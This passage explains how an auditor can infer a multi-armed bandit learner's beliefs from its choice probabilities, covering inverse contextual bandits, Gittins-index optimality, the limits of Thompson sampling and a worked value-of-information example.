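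This limit doesn't apply to beliefs, because a learner's choice probabilities can reveal what it believes about an arm even if it has pulled that arm only once and is badly wrong about it. An auditor needs the believed gap to judge whether the learner acted sensibly on its beliefs, and also needs the true gap to judge whether those beliefs were accurate.

Exploration reveals nothing about the size of the gaps between arms if it doesn't respond to what the learner finds. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner that pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) of T rounds, then plays the arm with the best average until the end. In a game of a million rounds, the learner could make 10,000 exploratory pulls, but the record of its choices would show only which arm had the best average after them.

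In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) had already tried to recover changing beliefs from data on liver transplants. The data record how doctors allocated organs but not how they judged the results. Hüyük and colleagues estimate how the importance of different patient and organ features changed over the years, which could show whether a new guideline had the intended effect. They assume that each decision follows a form of Thompson sampling.

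### Why this is not a test of Bayes-optimality

A learner can fit the assumed rule perfectly without being Bayes-optimal. *The Gittins Index* states that, in bandits where the index applies, a policy is optimal only if it always picks an arm with the highest index. A Bayes-optimal agent may therefore randomize only between tied arms, and its probabilities then can't be used to infer the size of any gap. In the example with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the learner is equally uncertain about both arms and expects more from the first, so the first has the higher index and a Bayes-optimal agent would always pick it.

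The assumed rule also doesn't depend on how many pulls are left. Even on the last pull of a game, this learner picks the second arm 30 percent of the time and gives up about 0.31 coins on average by its own estimate. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) point out in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* that Thompson sampling isn't designed to solve the planning problem.

Thompson sampling can also explore in the wrong way, as Russo and colleagues show with a game much like the earlier oracle bandit. It never picks the arm that would reveal the best one, because that arm is never the best itself. In the oracle bandit, it would try ordinary arms in turn until one gave a reward of 5, so its discounted reward would fall 9.64 short of the optimum.

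If the learner does plan ahead, the method can infer the wrong beliefs. A learner that often picks an arm for the information will appear to believe that arm is nearly as good as the best one.

An auditor can still use the recovered beliefs to apply the value-of-information standard. Suppose an agent knows one arm's payoff almost exactly, has a standard deviation of 1 for another, and picks the uncertain arm 30 percent of the time just before abandoning it. Under the Φ version, the agent believes the uncertain arm pays about 0.52 coins less, so it expects another trial to cost that much. If that trial revealed the arm's true average, the agent could expect to gain about 0.19 coins on each later pull by switching to the arm if it proved better. With at most two later pulls, even perfect information would be worth less than the trial costs, so the auditor can excuse the agent for quitting.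 With three or more, the verdict depends on how noisy a single pull is and how many later pulls the parties have agreed to count.
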